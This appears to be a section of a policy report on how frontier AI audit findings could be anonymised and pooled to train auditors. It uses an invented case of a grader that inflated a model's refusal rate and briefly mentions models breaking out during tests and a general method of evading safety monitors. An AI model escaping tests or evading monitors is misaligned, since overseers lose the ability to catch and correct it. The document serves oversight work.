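Suppose a published AI audit case contains several technical details, each of which fits one company in four. If *N* companies do this kind of work and the case contains *k* such details, the expected number of other companies that fit them all is:

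(*N* − 1) × (1/4)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Companies doing this kind of work | Others that fit one detail | Two details | Three details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 12 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 62 | 16 |

With 1,000 companies, a case can include three details and still fit about 16 others, but if there are only six companies, two details will probably identify the one audited. This calculation assumes that the details are unrelated, so it may understate or overstate the risk in a particular case. A former employee may need only one detail to recognize the company.

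Management-system auditors could fairly easily copy the PCAOB's method of naming the auditor but not the client, because a certification body with hundreds of clients could publish a nonconformity at "Company A, health care" without revealing which client it was. If a frontier AI auditor has only three clients, naming the auditor would narrow the candidates to three even before any technical details were considered, so a published case from a frontier audit should probably withhold the auditor's name as well.

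### One finding at three levels of redaction

An invented finding shows what learners lose as an editor removes more detail from it. A developer has promised not to release a model unless it refuses at least 95% of a set of dangerous questions about biology. Its records show that three days before release, a new model refused 388 of 400 questions, or 97%.

The auditor notices that the test took three hours, while the same test on the previous model took nine. The auditor asks to read the answers and finds that 212 of them stop mid-sentence. An engineer had lowered the maximum answer length to save money, and the scoring program counted every unfinished answer as a refusal. The engineer had reported this to a manager, who replied that it could wait until after the launch.

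Excluding the unfinished answers, the model refuses 176 of 188 questions, or 94%, just below the required level. The auditor then has the developer repeat 40 of the 212 questions with unfinished answers, using the normal length limit, and the model gives dangerous advice in 11. If that share holds for all 212, the true refusal rate is about 82%.

| Redaction | What the learner reads | What the learner has lost |
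|---|---|---|
| Light | The full account without names, dates or the messages between the engineer and the manager | The pressure to launch, and the chance to practise asking who already knew |
| Moderate | "A scoring program counted unfinished answers as refusals, so a model looked safer than it was." | The clue that led the auditor to the fault, and the figures showing how much it mattered |
| Heavy | "Pre-release testing did not adequately support the developer's conclusion." | The fault itself |

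The lightly redacted version is excellent for teaching, but readers could easily trace it to the developer if the developer had published the score of 388 out of 400. The moderately redacted version is safer, and an auditor who reads it will know to check for unfinished answers but won't learn to ask why a test finished so quickly, a question that could expose many other faults. The heavily redacted version is about as detailed as many public summaries, and a newcomer would learn almost nothing from it.

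For example, an audit might find that a 400-question biology test finished suspiciously fast. The running time is the most instructive detail, and it is also one of the least revealing, because any developer could have a test that finished too soon. An experienced auditor should therefore decide which details the lesson depends on before a lawyer removes anything. The editor could then change the subject from biology to hacking, cut the number of questions to 300 and alter the score, while keeping the suspicious running time. This would produce a simulated case with a fault that somebody actually encountered. The editor should tell readers that the details have changed, so that nobody cites the figures as evidence.

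Disguising the details won't work for every finding. If the fault depends on a training method that only one company uses, an editor who disguises the method will also remove the lesson. Such a finding can be shared only with readers who have agreed to keep it confidential.

### What AI auditors can already read

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. They rely heavily on news reports, so they are good at showing the variety of things that go wrong. Trainers can use them to choose faults for invented cases, and trainees can use them to learn categories of incident before a first audit. But news reports seldom mention whether anyone had audited the system or what the auditor saw. Inspection reports, by contrast, describe the auditor's work but often can't show whether any harm followed.

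Companies' own disclosures contain more technical detail. For example, Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed some transcripts. A trainer could turn this into a useful exercise by describing the search to trainees and asking how they would check that it covered everything. A good answer might be to count the test runs in a separate system, such as the billing records for computing time, and compare the totals. But the company still chooses what to disclose and writes with the outcome in mind.

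Independent investigations can change how other people audit. Raji and colleagues describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial-recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades, the institute began measuring these differences and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. If Gender Shades had been a confidential report to one company, that company might have fixed its product while the institute's tests stayed the same.

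From 2028, Illinois will require redacted audit reports, which will slowly add some material. If six developers each publish one report a year, learners will have only 30 after five years. The developers will redact the reports themselves, with no duty to preserve what is useful for teaching. The Illinois act also has rules on retaining audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Illinois will also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the deadline for the state's first annual report on these incidents. Because the state will receive both audit reports and incident reports, its annual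 report could state, for each incident, whether an earlier audit had covered the system and what the auditor had concluded. That information would be rare and valuable, and developers would not have to supply any extra documents.

### Proposals for pooling findings

#### A national clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would oversee AI audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards, and help fund them through fees from companies that opt in. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to audits, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

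The proposal's four recommendations don't include pooling audit findings, but a body that assigned auditors would know about every audit in the scheme and could require audit firms to contribute cases in return for accreditation. Joining is voluntary for companies, so a developer that doesn't want other auditors studying its failures could stay out. The cases would then come from more cooperative companies, which may have different problems.

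#### A closed casebook

Accredited auditors could share a casebook that the public can't read. Each would sign a confidentiality agreement and could lose accreditation for leaking a case. An editor could then redact the cases lightly, because the readers already have a professional duty to keep secrets.

Sparing people from audits to write the cases would be harder than finding the money, because every frontier auditor is short of staff. If each case needs three days from an experienced auditor, one from a lawyer and one from a reviewer, fifty cases would take 250 working days, including 150 from experienced auditors. If everyone earned METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 for about 230 days' work a year, the cases would cost roughly $550,000. That is small compared with the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest.

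The auditee shouldn't be able to veto individual cases. Raji and colleagues warn that audited companies may choose which findings to share and which to keep secret under a non-disclosure agreement. A casebook built that way would contain mostly mild failures that the company had handled well. A better contract would give general permission in advance and let the auditee object only to specific details. The editor should also include audits that found nothing wrong, for the reasons given in the discussion of rare faults.

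A closed casebook could weaken public disclosure if developers offered it as a substitute. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Customers and people harmed by a model would gain nothing directly from a casebook they can't read, so legislators should keep any duty to publish separate from the casebook.

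#### Delayed release

A case could be published after a delay of, for instance, two years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and rivals would gain little from the details. Delay reduces the harm of identifying the company but doesn't make identification less likely.

Delaying publication can make some lessons out of date. A trick for detecting deception in a particular model may be useless two years later, while the habit of asking why a test finished early should stay useful for decades. An editor could quickly release lessons about scoring, records and interviews, and hold back those about a model's inner workings.

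A casebook is possible only if auditors keep their files. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* reproduces an earlier version of the California act that required auditors to retain the documents they gave the auditee. Ideally, a casebook would also draw on interview notes and records of false leads. These may contain the most instructive material, but a cautious lawyer would want to destroy them first.

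#### Trainee secondments

An audit firm could lend a trainee to another firm for a few months. The trainee would sign the host's confidentiality agreement, join an audit with the client's consent, and read old files where the clients allowed it. Nobody would have to redact anything, so the trainee could see the awkward interviews as well as the final report. After returning to their own firm, the trainee could use the skills they had learned but not the clients' confidential information.

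Secondments teach only a few people at a time, and a small firm may not be able to spare anyone. The host also has to trust a competitor's employee. Secondments would work best between organisations that do different jobs, such as a certification body that knows how to interview managers and a frontier evaluator that knows how to test models. Each would learn skills it lacks, and neither would be likely to take the other's clients.

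### Candour, lawsuits and attackers

An auditee that expects its mistakes to become a lesson may tell the auditor less. The aviation system suggests that many people will report their own errors if they trust the promise of confidentiality. But pilots also get protection from a fine or suspension in return, while an AI developer that contributes a case gets nothing comparable. Its engineers may also worry that colleagues will recognise them.

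One option is to adapt the PCAOB's 12-month rule. If a developer fixed a fault in time, its case could be disguised and kept to the casebook. Otherwise, the finding would be published under the developer's name. The overseer would need to check that the developer had fixed its practice, not just retired the model. In the invented example, replacing the model would leave the fault in place if the scoring program still counted unfinished answers as refusals.

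Lawsuits are a harder problem. A casebook entry might help someone who is suing the developer, and a court might order the editor to reveal which company it describes. NASA largely avoids this risk by destroying the original reports and returning the names to the people who filed them. If a casebook editor did the same, nobody could later check the case's accuracy or trace an incident back to the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, without leaving a gap in liability. A narrow version could protect the act of contributing a case but leave the original evidence available to a court. Developers would find that less reassuring than full immunity, but full immunity could let them keep evidence of negligence out of court by contributing it to the casebook.

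When a finding could help attackers, the people who can fix the fault should hear about it first. According to ML Strategies, a 2026 executive order sets up a clearinghouse, coordinated by the US Treasury, to identify, confirm and repair software vulnerabilities. Audit findings could likewise enter the casebook only after the fault is repaired. Some weaknesses have no quick repair, such as a general method of evading the monitors that several developers use. Only a few specialists should be told about these, even though other auditors will then keep missing them.

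Most of these schemes need the auditee's permission. The easiest time to ask for it is before anyone signs the audit contract, because it would be much harder to negotiate after the first embarrassing finding. The six companies in the White House accord are about to sign their contracts. Stan reports that each also aims to convene an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance. The committees could ask whether the contract lets the auditor use disguised findings to train people at other firms.
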